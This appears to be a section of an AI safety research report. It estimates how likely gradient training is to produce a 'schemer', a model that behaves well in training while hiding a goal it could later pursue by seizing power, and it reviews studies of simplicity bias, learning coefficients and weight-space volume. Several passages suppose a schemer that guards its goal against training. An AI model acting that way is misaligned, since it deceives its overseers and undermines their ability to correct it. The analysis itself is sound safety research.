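The probability also depends only on the number of 1s, so a node that copies one input is as probable as one that tests whether its two inputs differ. The machine therefore reproduces the bias towards lopsided functions but has no bias among equally lopsided ones. A layered machine whose nodes are threshold functions can approximate a neural network. But drawing random weights does not choose uniformly among all Boolean functions, so Fink's exponents do not carry over directly.

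For real images, the evidence concerns only the direction of the effect. Mingard and colleagues randomly set the weights of ten-layer tanh networks 20,000 times and recorded how the networks labelled 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Raising the weight spread from 1 to 2 shifted the probability towards labellings with a higher critical sample ratio, a measure of complexity. After training on MNIST or CIFAR-10, networks with a larger spread or more layers made more errors on new images. Mingard and colleagues could not calculate how well each function would fit data in systems this large, but they argue that the same principles apply because the results resemble those from the small network.

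Mingard and colleagues cite work by Bhattamishra and colleagues that found a simplicity bias on Boolean functions in transformers, the architecture language models use. That work measured complexity by sensitivity, which is how often changing one input changes the output. Sensitivity correlates with other complexity measures, but like the critical sample ratio it is not a description length, so the result does not give an exponent.

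### From truth tables to goals

Applying a rate of one halving per bit to a schemer's goal means extrapolating from 128-bit truth tables to models with perhaps a trillion weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect P(f) to change little as a network gains parameters, once it is large enough to compute all the functions in question, because the bound depends mainly on the function's complexity and only weakly on the network. If this is right, the rate in a small network is a reasonable guess for a large one. However, the prediction concerns a fixed set of functions, and a larger model computes functions on far more inputs.

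Counting the functions that random weights produce cannot test the extension. Drawing weights 10^10 times reveals only functions with a probability of at least about 2^(-33). A function that includes a detailed world model has a description far longer than 33 bits, so if probability roughly halves with each extra bit, nobody will find one by drawing random weights. Testing the rate for goals would require the conditional experiment described earlier, with the world model held fixed.

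The complexity of a truth table is also a different quantity from the length of a goal. "Win at chess" is a short goal, but a table of the best move in every position would barely compress, because finding those moves takes a great deal of search that a compressor cannot detect. The simplicity-bias bound excludes maps that mainly produce outputs like this, which look random but have a short description, as the digits of pi do. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider this condition the least understood. Their evidence that networks meet it is that no function in their sample was both probable and complex. But random small networks rarely, if ever, contain a planner that pursues a goal. For a model that does, Lempel-Ziv complexity would mostly measure how complicated its behaviour is, and a schemer with a very short goal could have a more complex truth table than a non-schemer.

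A schemer and a non-schemer that behave identically in training have truth tables that differ only on inputs outside training, such as situations in which the schemer could seize power. The measured rate would apply to the complexity of their whole tables, including those inputs. Carlsmith's 50 bits, however, are bits of pointer length, and no experiment has compared pointer length with the probability of the resulting functions.

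## Converting parameters into bits of prior probability

Some estimates of a goal's size, such as Carlsmith's limit of a million parameters for a concept, are given in parameters instead of bits. To turn a saving in parameters into odds, we need to know how much prior probability a behaviour loses for each parameter it constrains.

### Prior probability as volume

The prior probability of a behaviour is the share of weight space that produces it, called its volume, measured by the distribution of the random starting weights. A volume of one part in 1,024 corresponds to ten bits. Finding that behaviour by guessing whole sets of weights at random would take about 1,024 tries on average. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes this relation between prior probability and the expected number of guesses.

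A weight that can take any value without affecting the behaviour doesn't reduce the volume, so it costs nothing. A weight that has to be right costs more the more precisely it has to be right, and the amount of data sets the precision. Estimating the bias of a coin works the same way. After n tosses we know the probability of heads to within about 1/√n. A million tosses give a precision of about 0.001, which distinguishes about 1,000 values between 0 and 1, and picking one of 1,000 values takes about 10 bits. With 10^12 tosses it takes about 20. In general,

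cost of one ordinary parameter ≈ log2 √n = ½ log2 n bits.

A weight is ordinary in this sense if the loss, the penalty that training reduces, rises with the square of the weight's distance from its best value. An error of size δ then raises the loss by about δ² per data point, or nδ² over n data points. The error is detectable only once this total reaches about 1, which happens when δ is about 1/√n. The number of bits needed to specify the weight also depends on how steeply the loss rises and how widely the starting weights are spread, but these add a constant that does not grow with n.

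One bit per parameter would be right for a data set of four points. At a million points, the rate is about ten bits per parameter, so a saving of 50 ordinary parameters amounts to about 500 bits. Applying this higher rate to Carlsmith's 50 parameters would be a mistake, because they started out as 50 bits of pointer length. If one weight can hold ten bits, a 50-bit pointer fits into five weights and still takes 50 bits. The higher rate applies to savings counted in weights from the start, such as the connections between a concept and the rest of the network.

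A weight that must stay close to zero is also constrained, and specifying it takes about as many bits as specifying any other constrained weight. Counting only the weights that an algorithm uses therefore leaves out those that must stay near zero to avoid interfering with it.

### The learning coefficient

Different parameters can give the same model, which the mathematician Daniel Murfet calls degeneracy in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Counting parameters therefore overstates how many bits of prior probability a model loses for its complexity.

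Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the count with a number called the learning coefficient, λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that is usually less important. Each ordinary parameter adds ½ to λ, so a model with d ordinary parameters has λ = d/2. Setting ε = 1/n gives back the cost of ½ log2 n bits for each.

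A network with two weights shows how λ can be smaller than d/2. Suppose the network multiplies its input by w1 and then by w2, and the correct output is always zero. The excess loss is about (w1 × w2)², so with ε at one in a million, the product has to be within 0.001 of zero. Either weight can be large as long as the other is small. If we draw both uniformly between −1 and 1, about 0.8% of the draws qualify, which corresponds to 7 bits. Two ordinary parameters would take about 20 bits and one would take 10. Here λ is ½ and m is 2, and the logarithmic factor accounts for the difference between 10 bits and 7.

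Now compare two solutions that fit the training data equally well, and write Δλ for the amount by which the schemer's coefficient is lower than the non-schemer's. Dividing one volume by the other gives

odds in bits ≈ Δλ × log2(1/ε),

plus a term from the constants c. As an example, let Δλ be 2.5, the equivalent of five ordinary parameters.

| Tolerance ε | Matching number of data points | Odds in bits | Odds |
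|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(-2) | 100 | 17 | 10^5:1 |
| 10^(-6) | 10^6 | 50 | 10^15:1 |
| 10^(-12) | 10^12 | 100 | 10^30:1 |

At one bit per parameter, saving five parameters would give odds of 32:1. With a million data points, saving five ordinary parameters is worth about 50 bits, which equals Carlsmith's limit.

So saving a given number of parameters doesn't correspond to fixed odds, and it is unclear which n applies to a goal. A language model may be trained on 10^12 or more pieces of text in pre-training but on far fewer episodes in the later stage that shapes its goals. Data points that a weight does not affect also provide no information about it. If only one data point in a thousand depends on a weight, that weight takes about 5 fewer bits to specify.

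The formula for V(ε) also describes the limit of very small ε, and a real network may be far from that limit. *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* describes a network with many neurons where the leading term is an integral over the distribution of neurons, instead of the rational number that singular learning theory predicts. In a certain idealisation, this holds as long as the number of inputs is less than exponential in the number of neurons. For such a network, λ would give the wrong odds at any realistic amount of data.

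### Volume as a code length

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn the volume formula into a statement about description length. They imagine a sender who transmits n data points by first sending a model of the data and then sending the data in a code based on that model. They prove that one such code exceeds the best possible length by only

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a constant.

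For a model with d ordinary parameters, this is the classical ½ log n per parameter. Their proof assumes that the data points are independent draws from one distribution, that the network can represent this distribution exactly, and that no possible outcome has a probability below some fixed minimum. They call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, and say their framework doesn't yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the stages when a model would most plausibly acquire its goals.

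The code assigns each model a codeword whose length is the logarithm of the ratio of the total volume to that model's volume. It is therefore the matching code for the prior, so the exponent *a* is 1 by construction and the simplicity it measures is Carlsmith's trivial kind. The theorem would help estimate the odds of a schemer only if someone could calculate λ for a goal without first measuring the goal's probability.

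Urdshals and colleagues also tested whether λ predicts how far one can compress a real network. They used the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were saved at many points in training.

1. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values.
2. They found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5.
3. They estimated λ by letting the weights wander randomly near their trained values and measuring how much the loss rose on average.

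In theory, the bits needed per weight should be about (λ/d) × log2(1/ε), so models with a larger λ should be harder to compress. They were, and the relation was close to linear over a large range of training steps (R² of at least 0.98). Part of this agreement arises because the estimated λ rises steadily during training. The plots look much the same with training steps in place of λ, and any other quantity that rose steadily might fit about as well.

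The absolute values of λ are a bigger problem for computing odds. The estimates are in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues list this among the method's unrealistic results. With λ at 500 and 6.9 billion weights, the formula would give less than a millionth of a bit per weight. The estimates also change with the procedure's settings. The experiment therefore supports using λ to rank the saved copies of one model by complexity, but it does not establish how many bits a difference in λ corresponds to.

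### Estimating the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, try to measure the volume directly. They consider the weights around a trained network that give nearly the same predictions, allowing a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of at most 0.01 nats, or about 0.014 bits. KL divergence is the average extra code length from using one network's predictions in place of the other's.

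1. Pick a random direction in weight space.
2. Move along it from the trained weights until the predictions differ by more than the cutoff, and record the distance r.
3. Repeat for many directions and average r^N, where N is the number of weights. The volume is proportional to this average.
4. Weight the result by the distribution that developers draw the starting weights from. Without this step, some volumes would be infinite, because some weights have no effect at all.

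The average is correct in principle but almost always far too low in practice. In a network with a million weights, a direction in which r is 1% longer contributes about 10^4,321 times as much, so nearly all the volume lies in rare directions that a sample of a few thousand is likely to miss. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. To find flat directions, they use information about steepness that common training algorithms already keep. This raised the estimates by many orders of magnitude, but how close they are to the truth is unclear. Large overestimates are very unlikely, since the chance of overestimating by a factor of 10^k or more is at most 10^(-k).

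For the Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8). That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight, which is more than the 32 bits commonly used to store a weight. Some of the excess may come from the estimator's bias. Some may be real, because training can move weights to values that are very unlikely under the starting distribution.

Their comparisons between networks are more informative. They trained one image classifier with 3.4 million parameters normally and another to do well on the training images but badly on a separate set. This "poisoned" network had the smaller volume at the end of training, as expected if networks that generalise badly are more complex. The difference also appeared when they measured volume only on ordinary training images, where the two networks behave alike. But the poisoned network had the larger volume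 for much of training.

The researchers hope that such estimates might eventually help to detect scheming, but the method is far too coarse for the odds considered here. An error of 100 orders of magnitude, which Scherlis and Belrose describe as imperceptible, is 332 bits, more than six times Carlsmith's limit on the total saving.

Scherlis and Belrose's results also disagree with those of Urdshals and colleagues about how many parameters are ordinary. When Scherlis and Belrose tightened the cutoff, the volume fell as it would if every weight were ordinary. For a model with 31 million parameters, this corresponds to a λ of about 15 million, whereas Urdshals and colleagues' method gives a λ in the hundreds. At a tolerance of one in a million, a λ of 300 reduces the prior probability by about 6,000 bits, and a λ of 15 million reduces it by about 300 million. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that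 their choice of KL divergence, or of the starting distribution, explains the difference. Until someone reconciles the two methods, a parameter in a real network could reduce the prior probability by anything from almost nothing to the full ½ log2 n bits.

Volume also determines only part of the odds after training. Scherlis and Belrose write the log odds of ending in one region of weight space rather than another as the log of the volume ratio plus the log of a density ratio, which measures how much more densely training fills the first region than the second. At the start of training the density ratio is 1, so the odds equal the volume ratio.

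### Why the simplest program may not be the shortest

In *Simple versus short* (2024), Murfet argues that λ can differ from program length even for ordinary computer programs. He considers a universal machine that reads a program from a tape and sometimes misreads a symbol. For example, it might misread one particular symbol with a small probability δ on each read. These error probabilities correspond to the weights of a network, and a program has a large volume if its output stays correct when they vary.

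If a single misreading spoils the answer, the answer is wrong with probability about δ. Murfet measures mismatch by squared differences in probability, so the mismatch is about δ², and a tolerance of ε allows δ up to √ε. The symbol then takes ½ log2(1/ε) bits, like an ordinary parameter. If the machine instead runs the program three times and takes a majority vote, the answer is wrong only when at least two runs go wrong, which has probability about 3δ². The mismatch is then about 9δ⁴, so δ can be as large as roughly ε^(1/4), and the symbol takes about half as many bits.

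Murfet proves a general version of this. If a program still gives the right answer after any s misreadings of a symbol, the symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2) to λ, instead of ½. He varies one symbol at a time, with two possible values, and assumes that the machine runs for a fixed number of steps.

The result means that a longer program can be more probable than a shorter one. Suppose a program of 1,000 symbols has no error correction, so λ is 500. Adding 100 symbols of unprotected voting code raises the length to 1,100 but lowers λ to about 300, with 50 from the voting code and 250 from the original symbols. At a tolerance of one in a million, the longer program is favoured by about 4,000 bits. A conversion rate based on program length would wrongly favour the shorter program.

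*Simple versus short* concerns Bayesian learning, and Murfet says that nobody knows whether neural network training also favours error correction. He suggests that backup heads, parts of a transformer that take over when another part fails, might be an example. He also speculates that a policy could correct its errors by controlling its environment, which might connect this kind of simplicity to goal-directed behaviour. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), the paper that grew out of the post, defines a learning coefficient for Turing machines and works through examples in which a machine's internal structure affects the coefficient.

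Robustness could count for or against schemers. If nearly any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well in training, then the weights that encode a schemer's goal can change a good deal without raising the training loss. For example, changing the goal from paperclips to stamps would not raise it. A similar change to a non-schemer's goal would usually lower its reward, so the weights that encode that goal can change less. But a schemer also has to infer what its developers want and decide to cooperate, and errors in either step would show up as bad behaviour. An estimate of Δλ would have to include both effects, and nobody has made one.

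### Whether volume follows program length

In *From SLT to AIT*, Lucius Bushnaq (2025) of Goodfire AI tries to connect the volume a function occupies in weight space to its program length. He starts with a predictor that gives equal probability to every program of a fixed length and updates by Bayes' rule. Short programs still get more probability, because the bits they don't use can take any value. He shows that this predictor's total error, in bits, is at most the length of the shortest program that generates the data, plus any randomness in the data. If the programs have limited time and memory, a similar bound holds for any program that predicts the data well within those limits.

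He then proves the corresponding result for networks. Take any setting of the weights w*, and let C be the cost in bits of the volume whose outputs match those of w* to within ε. A Bayesian learner that starts from a uniform distribution over the weights has, after N predictions, a total error of at most

C + Nε + the total error of w* itself.

For example, if C is 1,000 bits and ε is 0.0001 bits, over a million predictions the learner does at most 1,100 bits worse than w*. The proof assumes that the learner updates exactly by Bayes' rule. Unlike singular learning theory, it does not assume that the data points are independent draws from one distribution.

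C replaces the program length used in the first result, but it is a volume, and the proof does not show that functions with short programs have a small C. Bushnaq states two conjectures that, if both are true, would make C and program length agree up to a constant.

- A universal machine with enough time and memory can predict as well as the network does, at an extra cost of at most the length of a program that describes the network's architecture. He guesses that something like this is true, because a computer can simulate a network.
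- A network can predict as well as the machine does, at an extra cost of at most the volume, in bits, needed to build the machine inside the network. He thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since many cannot simulate a universal machine at all.

He suggests that the second conjecture might hold for recurrent networks, or for transformers that write out their intermediate steps, because these can simulate a machine with limited time and memory. He expected that ability to be enough for a proof, but the proof for transformers was harder than he thought.

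The claim that prior probability halves with each extra bit of program length in large networks therefore depends on the second conjecture, which is unproved. Even if someone proves it, the result will include a constant, the number of bits needed to build a universal machine out of weights. Like the length of a translator between two universal machines, this constant could easily exceed 50 bits and so reverse the odds.

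Bushnaq's C is stricter than the volume in singular learning theory because it requires the outputs to match on every possible input, whereas λ depends on the average loss over the training distribution. Weights that scheme and weights that don't can therefore belong to the same low-loss region, and λ doesn't measure how much of that region each occupies. C separates them because it also depends on what the network would do in situations that training never included. Bushnaq asks whether the random-wandering method researchers use to estimate λ could also estimate C, but leaves the question open.

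## Whether gradient training keeps the prior's odds

The exponents and volumes measured so far describe networks with randomly drawn weights. Developers train networks by gradient descent, so a rate fitted to the function prior applies to a trained model only if training arrives at functions roughly in proportion to their prior probability.

### How the training data cancel

Let S be the training set. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of a function f once we take S into account:

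P(f|S) = P(S|f) × P(f) / P(S).

P(S|f) is 1 if f gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. P(S) is the combined prior probability of all the functions that get every example right, so it is the same for every f. If f and g both get every example right, their posterior odds, P(f|S)/P(g|S), therefore equal their prior odds, P(f)/P(g).

The single unit with two weights shows the cancellation and how gradient descent can disrupt it. Suppose the only training example is the input (1, 0) with label 1. Three of the unit's six functions fit it: OR, copying the first input, and outputting 1 only when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Their prior probabilities are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1/2, so Bayes' rule doubles each of them and leaves the odds between them unchanged.

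Gradient descent works differently. The second input is 0 in the only example, so training never changes w2. If w1 starts below zero, training raises it in tiny steps. We can stop as soon as the unit answers correctly, when w1 is barely above zero, or continue until w1 is very large.

| Function | Prior | Bayes' rule | Gradient descent, stopped early | Gradient descent, run very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
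| OR | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Copy the first input | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | close to 1/2 |
| First but not second | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | close to 0 |

"Copy the first input" and "first but not second" are equally probable under the prior and fit the example equally well. But gradient descent favours "first but not second" by 3:1 if training stops early, and almost never produces it if training runs long enough. This case is extreme because it has only two weights and one example, so experiments are needed to measure the effect in real networks.

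### Reasons to expect rough agreement

Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so its steps are noisy. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) describes how SGD with a constant step size first moves towards a low point of the loss and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the distribution of parameter values it visits approximates a Bayesian posterior.

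According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017), SGD's noise would have to be equally strong in every direction and the same everywhere in weight space for SGD to sample from the posterior. SGD would then behave like Langevin dynamics, a physical process that does this when its temperature is right. The noise in real training is uneven, and a process like this can take a prohibitively long time to move between distant solutions.

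Hennick and De Baerdemacker's *Almost Bayesian* uses singular learning theory to study the late stages of training. It finds that SGD's long-run distribution in one neighbourhood, if it settles down, is effectively a tempered posterior that accounts for how accessible each region is. Tempering usually means giving the data more or less weight than Bayes' rule does. Tempering doesn't change the odds between two functions that fit the data perfectly, but accessibility does.

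Another argument does not require SGD to reach a steady state. If the regions of weight space that compute different functions differ in size by many orders of magnitude, a function with an enormous region probably also has an enormous basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which training reaches it. Evolution seems to work like this for RNA, where the shapes that random sampling produces most often are also the ones that evolution tends to reach first. The argument applies only to large differences in size, so it is little help in comparing two regions that differ by a factor of ten.

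### A million trained networks

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared the two probabilities directly. Its main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits.

1. They drew random starting weights, trained the network on 10,000 MNIST images and stopped as soon as it made no errors on them.
2. They recorded how it labelled 100 other images. These labels identify the function, so 2^100 functions fit the training set.
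3. They repeated this a million times and counted how often each function appeared.
4. They drew a million samples from the posterior of the matching neural network Gaussian process, and counted again.

For the functions that turned up often, the SGD and Bayesian probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, or about 3.3 bits. This is close agreement, because the average function that fits the training set has a probability of 2^(-100). The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples held 97.7% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the Bayesian probability. SGD made slightly more errors on the 100 images, 1.88% on average against 1.61%.

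The odds between two functions are affected by two such deviations, one for each function. If each is up to 3.3 bits and they point in opposite directions, the odds can be off by up to 6.6 bits. A prior advantage of 10 bits, or 1,000:1, could end up anywhere from about 10:1 to about 100,000:1 after training. An advantage of 3 bits could disappear or reverse.

Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations for a convolutional network on pictures of clothing, a network that reads film reviews word by word, and a small network on radar data. The match was often looser than for the digits, possibly because most of these tests used a loss function that requires a further approximation in the Bayesian calculation. Four variants of SGD also gave probabilities close to the Bayesian ones.

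The counts cover a narrow range of probabilities. A function that appears at least ten times in a million runs has a probability of at least 10^(-5), so the functions compared differ in probability by at most 17 bits. For less probable functions, the researchers could calculate only the Bayesian probability, which falls steeply as errors increase. They conjecture that SGD's probability falls in the same way.

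The discrepancy between SGD and Bayes' rule can also grow with the number of inputs. In these networks, errors on different images are roughly independent, so a function's probability is about the product of the probabilities of its individual labels. If SGD and Bayes' rule differ slightly on each image, the differences add up in the log odds between two functions, over the images that the functions label differently. A 3-bit discrepancy over 100 such images would grow to about 30 bits over 1,000 if the differences all favoured the same function, and to about 10 bits if they varied at random. A schemer and a non-schemer could behave differently on a vast number of inputs outside training.

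### Where the agreement breaks down

Agreement was much worse when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions that both methods found held 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's, so about three quarters of the training runs ended at functions that never appeared in the Bayesian sample. The trained networks also made more than twice as many errors on the test images, 13.4% against 5.8%. Mingard and colleagues think agreement fell because noisy labels weaken the bias in the posterior. A huge number of functions then have moderate probability, and differences in basin size no longer outweigh everything else that affects training.

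Goals may be in a similar position. If there are as many possible goals as Carlsmith supposes, the posterior may be spread thinly over them. Comparisons between individual goals would then be among those where training follows the prior least closely.

Training settings also change how likely each function is. In one test with the Adam optimiser, a common variant of SGD, the average error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 images to 2.67% with batches of 512. Making the steps four times larger brought it down to 2.14%. With a different loss function, larger batches lowered the error. The architecture, training images and prior were the same within each comparison, so training must have changed the odds between functions. An idealised version of gradient descent, with an infinitely wide network and infinitely small steps, missed functions that made up about a third of SGD's probability.

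In their later work on functions of seven binary inputs, Mingard and colleagues could check a wider range of complexities. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m randomly chosen training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 examples about once in 850 tries, a penalty of about 10 bits. They multiplied (1 − ε)^m by the complexity distribution P(K) and compared the result with the complexities of the functions that SGD found. The prediction captured the main trends for networks with weight spreads of 1 and 8.

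This is good evidence that training preserves the average odds between simple and complex functions in small networks. The comparison groups functions by complexity, so it does not show how well training preserves the odds between any particular pair.

### Guessing weights instead of training them

A cruder test of whether training matters is guess-and-check, in which a researcher draws complete sets of weights at random until one fits the training data. This samples exactly from the posterior. If the resulting networks do as well on new data as trained ones, gradient descent is not needed to explain why networks generalise.

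Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in 2022, according to Pakman and colleagues. It holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more volume. Testing it by guessing weights takes a lot of computation, because a network that guessed 32 yes-or-no labels independently would need about four billion tries to get them all right.

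Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared guess-and-check with SGD on the same networks, using up to 32 training examples in two categories. The guessed networks did worse on new data. Peleg and Hein attribute the earlier favourable result for guess-and-check to the way Chiang and colleagues initialised their networks and normalised the loss. Greater width improved the trained networks but not the guessed ones. Peleg and Hein found the effect of depth to be negative overall, but Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that guess-and-check improves with depth in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network.

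Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger training sets than Peleg and Hein and reached the opposite conclusion. They used methods from molecular simulation, rather than random guessing, to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their models, the most common test performance at low training loss was similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. In one of their examples, the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

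Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, and trained them to sort images into ten categories. They also took a random walk through the possible weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and kept a running estimate of how many settings have each pair of training and test accuracies. The walk was weighted towards pairs it had seldom visited, so that it also reached rare ones. They then used the estimate to find the most common test accuracy among settings that fit every training image, which is what guess-and-check would almost always give. The table shows percentages for the smallest of their three networks. Ordinary gradient descent uses all the training images at every step.

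| Data set | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST digits | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST digits | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Training's lead over random sampling shrank between 30 and 300 images in all twelve comparisons, which covered three networks, two data sets and two training methods. Between 300 and 600 images it shrank in only eight. At 600 images the lead was still 5 to 14 percentage points. The trend supports Pakman and colleagues' explanation, but it doesn't show that the lead would vanish with more data.

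The accuracy gap can also shrink without training coming any closer to the prior's odds. The number of settings falls off quickly on either side of the most common accuracy, and this peak becomes sharper as the training set grows. Near the peak, the logarithm of the number of settings roughly follows a parabola, so the distance below the peak in bits is roughly proportional to the sharpness times the square of the accuracy gap. If the gap halves while the peak becomes four times as sharp, the networks that training finds are as improbable under the prior as before. Pakman and colleagues do not report the distance in bits.

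Test accuracy is only indirect evidence about schemers, because a schemer and a non-schemer would both score well on new examples of the kind used in training. A finding that training and guessing generalise equally well would therefore not settle the odds of getting a schemer. The experiments mainly show that gradient descent has biases of its own, which are strongest when there is little data. The reward stage of a language model's training has comparatively few episodes, so it may fall in the range where those biases matter most.

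### Bits of complexity against bits of data

The Bayesian calculation also predicts what happens when a simpler function fits the data slightly worse. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, test whether networks make this trade-off as an ideal compressor would. The compressor uses a two-part code like the one in Urdshals and colleagues' theorem, with L bits for the model and then a further cost for each of N labels, and it chooses the model with the smallest total. A complex model that is ΔL bits longer and saves δ bits per example wins once

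N > ΔL / δ.

The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. In one set-up, the digit's colour gave the right answer 75% of the time and its shape always did. Encoding the label from the colour alone still takes about 0.81 bits per image, so a shape-based model that is 810 bits longer makes up for its extra length after about 1,000 images. In another set-up, shape was right only 85% of the time, while a strip of pixels at the edge of the image, combined with the colour, always gave the right answer. To use the strip, a network had to memorise up to 200 patterns.

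Marty and colleagues estimated L by training a network on one feature alone with increasing amounts of data. They added up how much worse its predictions were at each stage than at the end, so a feature that the network learns quickly counts as simple. They then trained small networks on the full task at many values of N and shuffled one feature at a time to find which one each network relied on. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks shifted gradually from one feature to the other, rather than abruptly as the compressor does.

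The correlation alone is weak evidence about the conversion rate. If networks gave each bit of complexity only half the weight of a bit of data, every switch would come at half the predicted N, and the correlation would be just as high. The points also lie close to the line where prediction equals observation, which is better evidence for a rate near one, though Marty and colleagues don't estimate the rate. They measure complexity from the network's own learning curve, so their measure already includes what is easy to learn by gradient descent. Their result therefore doesn't show that program length or pointer length would predict the switches as well.

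If the result carries over to goals, small differences in reward can outweigh the simplicity of a schemer's goal. Suppose the schemer's goal is 50 bits shorter, but its slightly worse behaviour loses 0.001 bits per training episode. The non-schemer is then favoured after 50,000 episodes. If the two behave exactly alike, δ is zero and no amount of training makes up the 50 bits. An ideal compressor would then always choose the schemer, even if its goal were only one bit shorter, whereas Bayes' rule would give odds of only 2:1. The gradual shift in real networks fits Bayes' rule better, though Marty and colleagues attribute it to networks that use both features at once.

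Measuring a goal's complexity this way would require examples where the goal affects the right answer. Ordinary training has no examples that separate a schemer from a non-schemer, so a researcher would have to construct them.

### When the path decides

Training is path-dependent if the order of its steps affects which function the network ends up with. Bayes' rule, by contrast, gives the same posterior whatever order the examples come in. One can test for path dependence by training many networks on the same data in each of several orders and comparing how often each function appears. Different results from different random starts are not a sign of path dependence, since sampling from the posterior also gives a different function each time.

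Language models are pre-trained before any training on reward, so reward training starts from a model that already has concepts and habits rather than from random weights. Such a model might come to seek reward on the episode before it understands its situation well enough to scheme. If scheming would earn the same reward, the gradient would not push the model towards it, however many bits shorter the schemer's goal is. Noise in the training steps or weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, could still make the goal drift. Either might eventually favour the shorter goal, but training may end first.

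The order in which goals form can also favour the schemer. A model that begins to scheme early has a reason to keep training from altering its goal, and if it succeeds, training won't replace it with a non-schemer, even if a non-schemer later has an advantage. In either case the odds depend on which goal forms first. That depends on what the model learns early, which a goal's length may not predict.

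The earlier split of the log odds into a volume ratio and a density ratio shows how strong such effects must be to reverse the odds. If the schemer's region is 10 bits larger, training has to fill the non-schemer's region more than 1,000 times as densely. The density ratios were mostly below 100 for the frequent functions in the clean digit experiment. They could have been much larger with noisy labels, and nobody has measured them for a model with goals.

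Scherlis and Belrose suggest a more direct measurement, estimating the volume of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour after training. They think this might be possible using the training Jacobian, a matrix that records how small changes in the starting weights change the final ones. This volume would include the effects of the training path, because it is measured over starting weights rather than final ones.

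## Computing the odds for a schemer

If training roughly preserves the prior odds, the odds for the schemer after training are about the same as its prior odds, 2^(a × ΔK), where ΔK is the number of bits the schemer saves. The tables below apply this rule to illustrative values of a and ΔK. The calculations are original to this report, and nobody has checked the results on a model that has goals.

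### Odds for one pair of goals

The table covers savings of up to 50 bits, Carlsmith's limit for a pointer. An exponent of 1 is the theoretical rate, and small networks with ordinary weights come close to it. Networks with a large weight spread had an exponent of about 0.65. The raw Lempel-Ziv exponents for RNA folding and the circadian clock were near 0.3, and the chaotic range of the logistic map gave about 0.1.

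| Goal saving ΔK | a = 1 | a = 0.65 | a = 0.3 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2:1 | 1.6:1 | 1.2:1 | 1.1:1 |
| 5 bits | 32:1 | 9.5:1 | 2.8:1 | 1.4:1 |
| 10 bits | 1,000:1 | 91:1 | 8:1 | 2:1 |
| 20 bits | 10^6:1 | 8,200:1 | 64:1 | 4:1 |
| 50 bits | 10^15:1 | 6 × 10^9:1 | 33,000:1 | 32:1 |

The exponent hardly matters for a saving of one bit, but for 50 bits the largest and smallest odds in the row differ by a factor of more than 10^13.

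These odds multiply the odds someone already has from other considerations. A person who puts the probability of a schemer at 10% before considering simplicity has odds of 1:9, so a factor of 9 makes them even. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* ends with a much lower estimate, "perhaps 0.1% or less", or odds of at most 1:999. The next table gives the saving needed in each case.

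| Exponent a | Bits for odds of 10:1 | Bits to move 1:9 to even | Bits to move 1:999 to even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.65 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 11 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 32 | 100 |

At a = 0.1, even the full 50 bits would raise 1:999 only to about 1:31, a probability of 3%.

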